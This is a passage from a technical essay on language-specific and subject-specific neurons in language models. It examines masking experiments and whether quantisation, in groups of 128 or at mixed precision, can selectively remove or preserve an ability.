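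```
LAPE = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + ... + p_k ln p_k)
```

With seven languages, a neuron active equally often in all of them scores ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out any that were not often active in at least one language.

Switching off the Chinese neurons in Meta's 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 lowered GPT-4's score for the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In one example, Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons and asked the model, in simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. It answered the question, but in traditional characters mixed with English sentences. This suggests that switching off the neurons harmed the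 model's control over how it wrote more than its understanding of what it read.

Related languages were harder to separate. Masking the French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as far as masking the Spanish neurons did (2.01). About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share characters. Similar programming languages are also hard to separate. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), ablating the neurons specific to C++ reduced performance on Java, which has similar syntax, by 36% in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Armstrong and colleagues did not include any pair as close as French and Spanish, and their damage matrices would probably have shown less separation if they had.

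Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that a neuron can be active on a language without the model's performance in that language depending on it. When they masked the neurons LAPE had selected in LLaMA-2-7B, scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed. Masking the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 34.7% to 34.1%, and masking the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 38.3%.

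Their own method, CRANE, starts from the model's output. It divides the output score among the neurons that contributed to it, then divides each portion among the neurons in the layer below, keeping the total constant. This gives every neuron a relevance for every text. CRANE selects the neurons whose relevance for one language is concentrated in occasional large values, and whose relevance for the other languages is spread more evenly. To score the resulting masks, Le and Li combine two fractions:

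```
precision   = loss on target / (loss on target + largest loss elsewhere)
recall      = loss on target / original score on target
LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The Vietnamese mask did best. It lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, from 37.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing on a four-option test. But it also lowered the English score by 10.6 points and the Chinese score by 6.5. Its precision was 0.58 and its recall 0.40, for a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. LAPE's three masks had LangSpec-F1 scores between 0 and 0.03. CRANE failed on Chinese, where its mask did less damage than a random one and had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the random mask.

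CRANE therefore found neurons that the model needs for Vietnamese, but it needs many of them for other languages too. Some of these side effects shrank after further training. When Le and Li applied the same Vietnamese mask to the chat version of the model, its Vietnamese score fell by 12 points and its English score by only 3.

Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by their activity, so Le and Li's objection applies to their selection method. It does not invalidate their results, because they measured the damage directly. They describe their effects as substantially larger than those of LAPE or CRANE, but the size of the masks may account for some of the difference from LAPE. Tang and colleagues' Chinese neurons made up about 0.2% of the 70-billion-weight model, while Armstrong and colleagues masked 2% for each language. The tests also differed, since Le and Li mostly tested whether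 a model could pick the right answer, and Armstrong and colleagues tested whether it could predict the text. If activity mainly identifies neurons involved in writing a language, masking them would harm text prediction more.

### School subjects

For the school subjects, Armstrong and colleagues used about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, divided into quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They recorded activations on the questions without the answer options because, in a pilot, including the options had made the model's internal state reflect the letter it was about to choose.

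No neuron in any of the three models had a share above 0.60, and the 99th percentile was at most 0.388. Compared with a random mask, masking the top 2% of neurons for a subject lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call these matrices flat, which is a little too strong because the target subject lost up to 2.4 times as much accuracy as the others. But nobody could use such a mask to remove biology and keep the rest, and the elementary science mask lowered accuracy on all four groups.

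The masks for any two subjects had less than 2% of their neurons in common, and those for any two languages less than 0.3%, so shared neurons do not explain the lack of separation. Almost entirely different sets of neurons can support the same abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues could nevertheless identify the subject of a question from the activations more than 85% of the time, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. A probe can do this without any specialised neurons. If 1,000 neurons were each more active on biology than on law by a tenth of a standard deviation, guessing the subject from one of them would be right about 52% of the time. Guessing from the sum of all 1,000 would be right about 94% of the time, assuming that they vary independently. But nearly all of each neuron's activity would serve other purposes, so switching them off would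 damage much more than biology.

The share may also miss some specialised neurons. Nearly every token of a Chinese text is Chinese, but most tokens in a biology question are ordinary English words. A neuron might have an activation of 1.0 on biological terms and 0.05 on everything else. If one token in twenty is a biological term, its average activation is about 0.10 on biology questions and 0.05 on the other three subjects. Its share is then only 0.39, even though it responds strongly only to biological terms. The absence of neurons above 0.60 therefore shows that no neuron is specific to a subject's text as a whole, but some may still be specific to its vocabulary.

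An earlier study, *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024), mapped the neurons in Llama-2-7B that mattered for questions in different academic fields. It found visible regions for the fields in the middle layers, and more scattered neurons for languages. Armstrong and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, but a map of important neurons does not show whether removing one field's neurons would spare the others.

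### Does separation follow the tokens?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that abilities get their own neurons "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese text consists largely of tokens that rarely appear in English, so training on Chinese tends to adjust one set of neurons and training on English another. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on either adjusts the same neurons. The explanation is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues inferred it from finished models and did not test it by training models on different data.

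Gaber, Dolev and colleagues came much closer to such a test in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026). They trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the number assigned to each token. They added invented facts to the training text and found that training on a fact in one copy did not help the model recall it in the other at all, even in a model with 7 billion weights. When they tied half of each token's input vector to that of its counterpart, training on a fact in the other copy became 83% as useful as training on it in the same copy.

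This supports the idea that different tokens are enough to keep knowledge separate, although Gaber and colleagues measured facts, not neurons. But knowledge also failed to transfer when both copies used the same tokens with scrambled meanings, so sharing tokens was not enough to join them. Different tokens also don't fully explain the separation between real languages. Replacing Arabic words with English counterparts, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the usefulness of a fact seen in the other language only from 0.9% to 12.6%.

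*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about neurons. The researchers used LAPE to find the neurons for languages in their usual script, and again for the same sentences in Latin letters. For Hindi, the two sets were almost entirely different. Across the tested languages with non-Latin scripts, the overlap was generally below 30%, and the romanised text shared almost no neurons with English. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less. The neurons therefore seem to depend more on a language's written form than on its grammar.

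This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove a language. A mask based on Chinese characters might leave the model able to read and write Chinese in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a mask could leave that ability intact.

Armstrong and colleagues argue less convincingly that the Chinese mask affected Llama and Qwen differently on GSM8K because the two models had seen different amounts of Chinese mathematics in training. The mask lowered Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen's by only 1.3. The researchers had no figures for the training data, and Alibaba's Qwen probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Meta's Llama, so their explanation seems to imply a larger drop for Qwen.

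It is also doubtful that separation occurs only where tokens differ. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks of four kinds: grammar and word meaning, formal reasoning, social reasoning, and physical reasoning. They used pairs of problems that differed in one detail and had different answers. A neuron scored highly for a task if its activation changed between the two versions and the model's answer was sensitive to that change. They then ran the models on a second task, giving the top 0.1% of neurons for the first task the activations they had on the other version of each problem. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were of the same kind and 2.5 when they were not. Arithmetic and code counted as one kind and shared neurons,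 which fits the loss on GSM8K.

The social and physical tasks were both in everyday English, so their tokens differ far less than those of English and Chinese. Switching off the physical reasoning neurons still lowered scores by 16.0 points on other physical tasks and by 4.1 points on tasks of other kinds. For the social reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. The tasks did differ in vocabulary, but Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning did not fully explain which neurons the tasks shared.

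Three differences could explain why Han and colleagues found separation where Armstrong and colleagues did not. Han and colleagues used larger models, selected neurons by their effect on the answer, and changed far fewer of them. The last difference may matter a great deal. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the loss on other kinds of task rose from 2 points to nearly 17. A 2% mask may be too coarse to reveal abilities that rely on a few hundred or a few thousand neurons. Physical reasoning also differs from physics as a school subject, which combines reasoning with many facts, so subjects may still lack neurons of their own even if kinds of reasoning have them.

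## Why quantising in groups of 128 could not single out those neurons

Masking a language's neurons ruins the model's predictions in that language but barely affects its predictions on other texts. Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether quantisation could exploit this separation. A developer might round everything except the selective neurons to save memory without harming any language, or round only the Chinese neurons, coarsely enough to harm the model's Chinese. Both uses require giving the selective neurons a different precision from their neighbours.

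### A test with nothing to treat

Armstrong and colleagues tested only W_down, rounding it to 4 bits in groups of 128 and converting the results back to 16-bit numbers. This saves no memory, but the model behaves as a quantised one would. They planned three versions. The uniform version rounded every group. The core version would round only groups in which none of the 128 neurons was selective, and the inverse version would do the opposite.

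No group qualified in any of the three models. The core and inverse versions therefore changed no weights, and their NLL matched the unquantised model's to four decimal places. Because nobody rounded the Chinese neurons separately, the experiment does not show how rounding them coarsely would affect Chinese or the other languages.

Only the uniform version changed the model. It raised NLL by between 0.028 and 0.081 nats, and the increase was not consistently larger for any one language. Armstrong and colleagues call this consistent with rounding affecting only the neurons that all languages share. But the uniform version rounded the selective neurons' weights too, so we can't tell from it which neurons caused the increase. We would also expect similar increases on all four texts if rounding added a small error to every neuron.

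The paper is unclear about which groups the two selective versions were meant to cover. Its formula for the core includes every neuron missing from at least one of the four masks. Because the masks barely overlap, that would be nearly every neuron, and the core version would have rounded almost everything. The results section gives a more sensible rule, that all 128 neurons must fall below "the selectivity threshold", but does not state the threshold's value. The inverse version must have covered only groups made up entirely of selective neurons, because if one selective neuron had been enough, this version would have rounded the whole matrix and matched the uniform one.

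### How often a group has no selective neurons

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the position of the neurons rules out selective quantisation by group. They argue that a few neurons carry each language and that these lie scattered among the others. Since all weights in a group get the same precision, they reason, a developer can treat only groups that contain one kind of neuron. The masking experiments support the claim that only a few neurons are involved, for both languages and code, but the other claims are less secure.

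The groups in every row of W_down begin and end at the same columns, so whether a group qualifies depends only on which block of 128 neurons it crosses. Mistral-7B has 112 blocks in each layer and 3,584 in total, and the three models have 7,336 between them. If a fraction p of the neurons is selective and their positions are random, then

```
probability that a block has no selective neurons   = (1 − p)^128
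probability that a block has only selective neurons = p^128
```

The paper gives one such probability. The figures below were calculated separately by applying the first formula to various densities from the paper.

| Selective neurons | What the percentage refers to | Average number per block | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | share above 0.60 in Llama | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 1.14% | share above 0.60 in Qwen | 1.5 | 0.23 |
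| 2% | one mask | 2.6 | 0.075 |
| 8% | all four masks | 10.2 | 0.00002 |
| 12% | lowest density stated for the test | 15.4 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| 21% | highest density stated for the test | 26.9 | 8 × 10^−14 |

With all four masks marked, the expected number of free blocks in the three models together is 0.17, so finding none would be the most likely outcome.

A block made up only of selective neurons is practically impossible at any of these densities. At 2%, the probability is about 3 × 10^−218. If Chinese neurons were positioned at random across the whole model, the chance that Mistral had even one block with 13 of them, a tenth of the block, would be below 1%.

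A developer could coarsely round every group that contains a Chinese neuron, even if it also contains other neurons. If 2% of the neurons are Chinese neurons, that would be 92% of the groups, which is hardly different from rounding the whole matrix. Those groups would contain an average of 2.8 Chinese neurons and 125 others.

### Which neurons counted as selective

Armstrong and colleagues put the density of selective neurons at 12% to 21% without explaining where these figures come from. Their four masks cover at most 8% of the neurons, and only 0.65% to 1.14% pass the 0.60 threshold they use elsewhere. They also report a chance of 2.2 × 10^−8 that a group of 128 in the densest model contains no selective neurons, which corresponds to a density of about 13%, not 21%. At 21% the chance would be about 280,000 times smaller. A mask of fixed size would give every model the same density, so they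 probably used a lower cut-off on the share, but this is a guess.

The cut-off cannot have been 0.60. In Llama-3.2-3B, 0.65% of the neurons is about 1,490, and the model has 1,792 blocks, so at least 300 blocks must contain none of these neurons, however they are arranged. If the neurons were placed at random, about 780 blocks would contain none.

The number of abilities a developer marks at once matters as much as the threshold. Someone who wants to remove only Chinese has no reason to avoid groups containing Spanish neurons. If the neurons in the 2% Chinese mask alone were placed at random, about 270 of Mistral's 3,584 groups would contain none of them. The smallest mask, with 0.5% of the neurons, already caused most of the damage to Chinese in Mistral. Random placement of those 2,293 neurons would leave about 53% of the groups without any, and every possible arrangement would leave at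 least 36%.

So the finding that no group qualifies depends on marking several abilities at once with a loose cut-off. It would not hold for the most concentrated ability with a strict cut-off. The finding that no group consists only of targets is more robust. Even with the small Chinese mask, a group that contained any target would have one or two Chinese neurons and about 127 others.

### How scattered the neurons are

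The order in which a feed-forward block's neurons are stored does not affect its output. There is no obvious reason for training to put similar neurons side by side, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that their positions within a layer are random. Armstrong and colleagues did not count the selective neurons in each group of 128 and compare the counts with chance, which would have tested this assumption.

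Finding no free blocks is only weak evidence that the neurons are scattered. At a density of 12%, random placement should leave none. If the neurons came in adjacent pairs, a model of this size would still have only about one free block, so the test could easily miss that much clustering. It would have detected longer runs, because unbroken runs of four would leave about 2% of the blocks free, or dozens in each model.

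Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers, so their positions across layers are clearly not random. English and code neurons are spread more evenly. Armstrong and colleagues plot each layer's count relative to the fullest layer, without giving totals, so the effect on the groups is uncertain. Suppose that half of Mistral's 9,175 Chinese neurons were in its last two layers. They would make up 16% of the neurons there, and an average group would contain about 20 of them instead of two or three. A developer could then coarsen groups in those two layers and leave the other 30 alone. The treated groups would still consist mostly of other neurons, but the targeting would be several times better than the average for the whole model suggests.

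The group size also matters. Armstrong and colleagues write that selective neurons are interleaved "at every spatial scale accessible to standard group quantization", but they tested only groups of 128. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer 4-bit formats with smaller groups, MXFP4 with 32 weights per group and NVFP4 with 16. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support both in hardware.

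If 8% of neurons were selective and randomly placed, about 7% of groups of 32 and 26% of groups of 16 would contain none of them. With a single 2% mask, a developer using groups of 16 would have to coarsen only 28% of the groups, compared with 92% for groups of 128, and each coarsened group would contain about 15 bystanders instead of 125. A group of 16 made up only of targets would still be practically impossible, with a probability below 10^−17 even at 8% density.

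Smaller groups also make rounding more accurate, which is a drawback for anyone trying to cause damage. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that rounding Meta's OPT-175B to 2 bits gave a perplexity of 9.58 with groups of 128 and 8.94 with groups of 32, compared with 8.34 before rounding. The method rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors so far. A developer trying to damage an ability would leave out that compensation.

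### One precision for a whole matrix

The argument assumes that a developer can give each group its own precision. Groups in an ordinary 4-bit file have their own scales, but they all use the same number of bits. Hyojung Han's *Beyond Bitwidth* (2026) tested this assumption on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM joins W_gate and W_up into one unit and the attention block's query, key and value matrices into another, and each unit must have a single precision. When Han gave the query matrix 4 bits and the key and value matrices 8, vLLM failed to load the model. Even a perfectly pure group could not have had its own bit width in vLLM.

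This is a limitation of the software, not of quantisation itself. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) kept selected input channels of each matrix at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 3. Each input channel is a column of the matrix, and each column of W_down corresponds to one neuron. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 23.54 to 11.39, close to the unquantised model's 10.86. They rejected mixed precision as a final method because it is hard to run efficiently on hardware.

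Their alternative was to change how finely a neuron's weights are rounded without changing the number of bits. They multiply a column by a factor s before rounding, then divide the corresponding activation by s, so that the product would be the same if there were no rounding. The group's step usually stays the same, because a single column rarely contains the group's largest weight. The rounding error is therefore about as large as before, but the division by s shrinks its effect on the output:

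```
new error / old error ≈ (new step / old step) × (1 / s)
```

Doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels in this way reduced OPT-6.7B's perplexity at 3 bits from 23.54 to 11.92. Raising s to 4 gave a slightly worse 12.36, because the larger columns increased the step in about a fifth of the groups, which rounded the other weights in those groups more coarsely.

The same method should work in reverse. Suppose a developer divides a Chinese neuron's column by 4 before rounding and multiplies its activation by 4, which only requires changing its row of W_up. At 4 bits, the rounding steps for that column would be four times as large relative to its weights, about as coarse as 2-bit rounding. The other neurons in the group would keep their precision. Dividing the column by 32 instead would make every weight in it round to zero.

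Lin and colleagues used scaling only to protect weights, and Armstrong and colleagues did not try it. If scaling worked in reverse, a developer could round some neurons more coarsely than others without needing pure groups. This would save no memory, because every weight would still take up 4 bits.

### Groups that lie inside one neuron

Whether a group mixes neurons also depends on its direction in the matrix. Groups normally run along the rows, so each covers 128 consecutive inputs to one output. This mixes neurons in W_down, where each input comes from a different neuron, but not in W_gate or W_up, where each output belongs to a single neuron.

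The published methods and their code agree on this direction:

- Frantar and colleagues round each row on its own grid, and can divide it further into groups of consecutive weights.
- vLLM's *gptq_quantize*, an implementation of that method, finds the group of a column by dividing the column's number by the group size and discarding the remainder.
- AutoAWQ, a program based on Lin and colleagues' method whose code Gemfury hosts, cuts the matrix along its input dimension and calculates one scale for each piece.
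- danieldk.eu's *GPTQ Checkpoint Format* describes the same arrangement: rows are outputs, and the groups divide the inputs.

In Mistral-7B, each row of W_gate and W_up has 4,096 weights, or exactly 32 groups. Two thirds of each neuron's weights are therefore in groups that contain no other neuron's weights. Rounding those groups coarsely would distort the neuron's activation and leave the other activations in the block unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues quantised only W_down, so their result is not evidence about the other two matrices.

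Even in W_down, a developer could run the groups down the columns. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Channel Dimensions to Isolate Outliers for Low-bit Weight Quantization*, tried this to improve accuracy. A few inputs to a matrix can be far larger than the rest. Ordinary groups spread the weights that multiply those inputs across groups in every row, while grouping by column keeps them together.

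Heo and colleagues quantised LLaMA-2-7B to 4 bits in groups of 128, grouping weights against the usual direction in W_down and in the query, key and value matrices. Each group in W_down then belonged to a single neuron. Compared with the usual direction, perplexity fell from 9.22 to 9.09 (the unquantised model scored 8.79), and the MMLU score rose from 44.54% to 45.21%. However, they gave all groups the same number of bits and did not look for neurons that serve a language or a skill.

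If W_down used column groups and the other two matrices used ordinary groups, all 12,288 weights of a Mistral neuron would lie in 96 groups of its own wherever the neuron was, so interleaving would no longer matter. The developer would still need software that accepts column groups and, to save memory, groups of different precision. vLLM's code also has an option to sort the columns by activity before forming groups, so neighbouring columns in the file need not share a group.

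Scattered neurons make it hard to save memory by choosing precision group by group, but a developer can still delete them. AutoAWQ's code recovers a weight by subtracting the zero point from the stored number and multiplying by the group's scale, so a scale of zero makes all 128 weights in the group zero. Setting the 32 scales in a neuron's row of W_up to zero would therefore make its activation zero for every input, as masking does. An ordinary 4-bit file could store a model without its Chinese neurons in this way.

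### How little 4-bit rounding damages

If Armstrong and colleagues had managed to round only the Chinese neurons' weights in W_down to 4 bits, they would have changed some of the weights that the uniform version changed, by the same amounts. The uniform version raised the loss by at most 0.081 nats, which raises perplexity by about 8%, so the targeted version would probably have raised the loss on Chinese by no more than that. Masking's average damage to the target was about 22 times as large in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was smallest, and its damage to Chinese in Mistral was about 106 times as large.

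In a rough calculation where the 128 weights in a group follow a bell curve, the smallest and largest are about 5.2 standard deviations apart on average. With 4 bits, that range has 15 steps, each about 0.35 standard deviations wide. The typical rounding error is the step divided by the square root of 12, or 0.10 standard deviations, so a rounded neuron adds nearly the same vector as before. Masking a neuron removes that vector entirely. It has the same effect as replacing the neuron's weights in W_down with zero, which gives a typical error of a full standard deviation.

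Rounding the other matrices as well would make little difference to this. When Heo and colleagues used the usual groups of 128, perplexity rose from 8.79 to 9.22, an increase in loss of less than 0.05 nats. Frantar and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 4 bits with one scale for each row, which is coarser, and perplexity rose from 10.86 to 12.10, or 0.11 nats.

A developer would need fewer bits to remove an ability by rounding. Hyojung Han tested several precisions on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using questions in English and Korean as well as numerical and reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of the original model's correct answers that the rounded model also got right. "Nearest" means plain rounding, without GPTQ's compensation.

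| Bits | Method | All questions | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPTQ | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| 3 | GPTQ | 74.8 | 57.5 |
| 3 | nearest | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| 2 | GPTQ | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| 2 | nearest | 14.3 | 28.4 |

At 4 and 3 bits with GPTQ, Korean degraded more than the average, even though it was not targeted. Uniform rounding can affect languages unequally, although Armstrong and colleagues found similar losses on their four texts. But Korean degraded less than the average with plain rounding at 3 bits and with both methods at 2 bits, so uniform rounding is not a dependable way to weaken a chosen language.

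At 2 bits the damage was general. The GPTQ version repeated itself on all 1,302 questions that required a written answer and never produced an answer that the scoring program could read. Keeping the attention blocks at 4 bits and rounding only the feed-forward blocks to 2 left 12.0% of the correct answers, almost as bad as rounding everything to 2 bits. Coarsening every group that contains a Chinese neuron could also cause general damage, because if 2% of neurons are Chinese, those groups make up 92% of W_down. The loss might be smaller than Han's, because Han also rounded W_gate and W_up.

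Low precision doesn't always destroy an ability either. In *Few Bits, One Law* (2026), a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights had a perplexity of 7.73. Plain rounding to 2 bits raised this to about 360,000 and GPTQ raised it to about 7,300, but training the model with its weights rounded kept it at 9.29. Size helps too, and OPT-175B had a perplexity of 9.58 at 2 bits. A neuron with 2-bit weights can evidently still do much of its work if the other weights adapt to the errors. Rounding a language's neurons to 2 bits might therefore leave more for later training to recover than setting them to zero would, though none of these experiments tested whether training could restore an ability that rounding had removed.

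## Choosing precision by weight, by group or by layer

Mixed precision means storing some of a model's weights with more bits than others. Developers use it to save memory while keeping an ability they need. If a model kept only the abilities whose weights stayed precise, a developer could also use it to remove an ability, by storing that ability's weights with fewer bits. Both uses require that precision affect one ability more than the rest. Researchers have chosen precision for single weights, for groups of weights and for whole layers, and their results show how selectively it can affect abilities.

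### A score for each weight

Xiao and colleagues keep the weights that matter most to a chosen task at 16 bits and round the rest to 2 or 3. To rank the weights, they estimate how much rounding each one would raise the model's error on examples of the task. Multiplying a small change in a weight by its gradient gives the expected change in error:

```
error after ≈ error before + gradient × (rounded weight − weight)
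```

For example, suppose a weight of 0.12 has a gradient of −0.5 and belongs to a group whose weights range from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits the weight rounds to 0.10, and the expected increase in error is 0.01 nats. At 2 bits it rounds to 0, and the expected increase is 0.06 nats.

A weight that already lies on an allowed level does not change, so this estimate gives it a score of zero even if the model depends on it heavily. That is risky because the rounded values come from a trial run. In the final run GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights as it goes, so a weight that looked safe may change after all. Xiao and colleagues therefore multiply by the size of the weight as well:

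```
score = |weight| × |gradient| × |rounded weight − weight|
```

Kum and colleagues multiplied the first two factors, size and gradient, to rank weights when they looked for coding weights to delete. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, that ranking was nearly as good as one using all three factors for choosing which weights to protect. When they rounded Llama-3-8B-Instruct to about 2 bits, its MMLU score was 33.0 with weights ranked by size alone, 42.7 by gradient alone, 47.9 by size times gradient and 49.2 by all three factors.

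Xiao and colleagues keep about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits. In a model of this size that is about 24 million, almost exactly as many as Kum and colleagues deleted to stop Llama-3.1-8B from programming. The fraction is small because each protected weight takes up 32 bits, 16 for its value and 16 for its position. If r is the protected fraction and the other weights have N bits, then

```
average bits = N × (1 − r) + 32 × r
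```

With N at 2, protecting 0.35% of the weights gives an average of about 2.1 bits. Protecting 5% would give 3.5 bits, which takes more memory than rounding every weight to 3 bits. Protecting a small fraction can still make a large difference because most of the harm from rounding comes from a few weights. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) found that 1% of the weights sometimes accounted for more than 75% of the total rounding error.

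### What rounding to 2 bits destroys

Xiao and colleagues compared their method with four others on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPTQ gives every weight the same number of bits, and SliM-LLM assigns bits by group. SpQR and SqueezeLLM keep some individual weights at 16 bits but choose them differently. Each method used examples of the task to decide how to round the model.

| Method | What gets extra precision | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU |
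|---|---|---|---|---|
| unquantised | – | 16 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ | nothing | 2.00 | 2.9 | 26.8 |
| SliM-LLM | groups | 2.125 | 20.1 | 34.8 |
| SpQR | single weights | 2.14 | 1.2 | 25.9 |
| SqueezeLLM | single weights | 2.15 | 2.1 | 26.3 |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | single weights | 2.10 | 36.1 | 49.2 |

Plain GPTQ left the model scoring little better than guessing, which would get about 25 on MMLU. The model scored between 26 and 28 on each of the three sets of subjects that Xiao and colleagues tested separately: humanities, social sciences, and science and mathematics (STEM). When asked to write a database query, it produced only slashes. Ordinary text suffered too. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.14 to 410.63, a 4.2-nat increase in loss. Rounding everything to 2 bits therefore harmed everyday English more than the masks of Armstrong and colleagues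 typically harmed their targets, where the average increase was 1.8 to 3.4 nats.

In other models, some abilities fail before others. After plain 2-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score fell from 73.9 to 38.2, while its GSM8K score fell from 81.0 to 4.6. Xiao and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may build up when a model has to write a long answer. Because a word problem needs several correct steps in a row and a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, this could explain the larger drop on GSM8K without rounding having removed mathematics in particular.

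Accuracy falls far less at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that rounding to 4 or 8 bits usually lowered accuracy by 1% to 4%, although a few combinations of model and task lost much more. Llama-2-7B, for example, lost 14% at recognising toxic comments when rounded to 4 bits. They also counted neurons that stayed inactive on every example, to check whether rounding had switched any off. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the inactive share barely changed, from 23.35% before 4-bit rounding to 23.43% afterwards.

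How a method scores weights probably matters more than whether it chooses them singly or in groups, because SpQR and SqueezeLLM also choose single weights and did worse than SliM-LLM, which chooses groups. Xiao and colleagues estimate each weight's effect on the model's final error at the task, whereas SpQR and SliM-LLM measure only how rounding changes the output of one matrix. The comparison also put SpQR at a disadvantage. The scales for its small groups take up extra space, so Xiao and colleagues had to round its ordinary weights to 1 bit to stay near 2 bits. They note that it might do better with other settings.

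### Abilities left unprotected

None of these experiments aimed to remove an ability, but one shows how a model performs on one subject when the protected weights were chosen for another. Xiao and colleagues chose the weights to protect using humanities questions, STEM questions or Wikipedia text. They then tested each model on the humanities, where the unquantised model scored 63.4.

| Examples used to choose the weights | Humanities score at 2 bits | Humanities score at 3 bits |
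|---|---|---|
| humanities | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| STEM | 37.6 | 59.9 |
| Wikipedia | 31.2 | 56.5 |

At 2 bits, protecting STEM instead of the humanities lowered the humanities score by about 10 points. The effect was somewhat selective, but the STEM score still fell from 54.9 to 41.1 when Xiao and colleagues protected STEM. Measured above the 25 points expected from guessing, the model kept about 54% of its STEM performance and 33% of its humanities performance. This falls well short of removing the humanities and keeping the sciences. At 3 bits, the model kept much more of its performance on both the protected and unprotected subjects, and the difference of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

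School subjects may be unusually hard to separate. Armstrong and colleagues could not separate them by masking neurons either, though they separated languages cleanly. Xiao and colleagues did not run a test that protected English and measured Chinese, which might have shown a much larger gap.

The examples affect how GPTQ compensates for rounding errors as well as which weights are protected, so they can matter a great deal even when every weight has the same precision. With plain GPTQ at 3 bits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 52.0 on GSM8K when the examples came from GSM8K and 17.5 when they came from general web text. On MMLU the equivalent scores were 56.3 and 45.7. At 4 bits the choice of examples changed the GSM8K score by only 2.4 points.

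A developer might try to use this to remove one subject, by leaving it out of the examples and rounding to 3 bits. The examples would then have to cover everything else the model should keep. Even when the examples were general web text, which covers a lot, the model lost about half of its MMLU performance above chance.

Protecting many abilities separately would also use up the memory that low precision saves. If 20 abilities each needed a different 0.35% of the weights, 7% of the weights would be protected and the average would be 4.1 bits per weight. Rounding the whole model to 4 bits would take less space and do little damage to any ability. The average would be lower if the abilities shared many of their important weights, but it would then be harder to leave one of them unprotected.

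Someone who wants to remove an ability but doesn't need to save memory could round only the weights that score high for that ability and low for the others. At 2 bits the smaller of these weights would become zero, so rounding them would be a milder form of the deletion that Kum and colleagues carried out.

### Whether important weights lie together

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *SliM-LLM*, assign bits to blocks of 128 neighbouring columns. A block contains one ordinary group from every row of the matrix, and all of these groups get the same number of bits. The researchers first score each weight by how much the matrix's output would change without it, which is roughly

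```
score ≈ (weight × sum of squared inputs)²
```

where the inputs are the numbers that the weight multiplies over a sample of text. They average the scores within each block and rank the blocks. For an average of 2 bits, the highest blocks get 3 bits, an equal number of the lowest get 1, and the rest get 2. To decide how many blocks to move up and down, they try every possible number and keep the one that changes the matrix's output least. A matrix with 4,096 columns has 32 blocks, so there are only 16 numbers to try.

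Plain GPTQ at 2 bits raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 152.31, while SliM-LLM raised it only to 14.58. In tests on OPT models, giving the extra bits to random blocks did not help, so the blocks differ in importance.

Each column of W_down belongs to one neuron, so these blocks are the same sets of 128 neurons that Armstrong and colleagues examined. They found language-selective neurons in every one. Huang and colleagues, however, report that important weights cluster. In one attention matrix of LLaMA-7B, for example, their plots show high scores around columns 2100, 3218 and 3853.

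Their explanation for the clustering has a gap. They observe that a few tokens produce extremely large activations and are often adjacent in a text, and conclude that important columns should be adjacent too. But a column corresponds to one entry of the input vector, not to a position in the text. Large inputs make a column important, but they don't explain why the columns beside it would also be important.

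The method would work even if important columns were not clustered. The score grows with the fourth power of the inputs, so a column whose inputs are ten times as large as its neighbours' scores 10,000 times as high. One such column raises the average of its block about 79-fold. If these columns were placed at random, some blocks would contain one and others would not, so the block averages would still differ.

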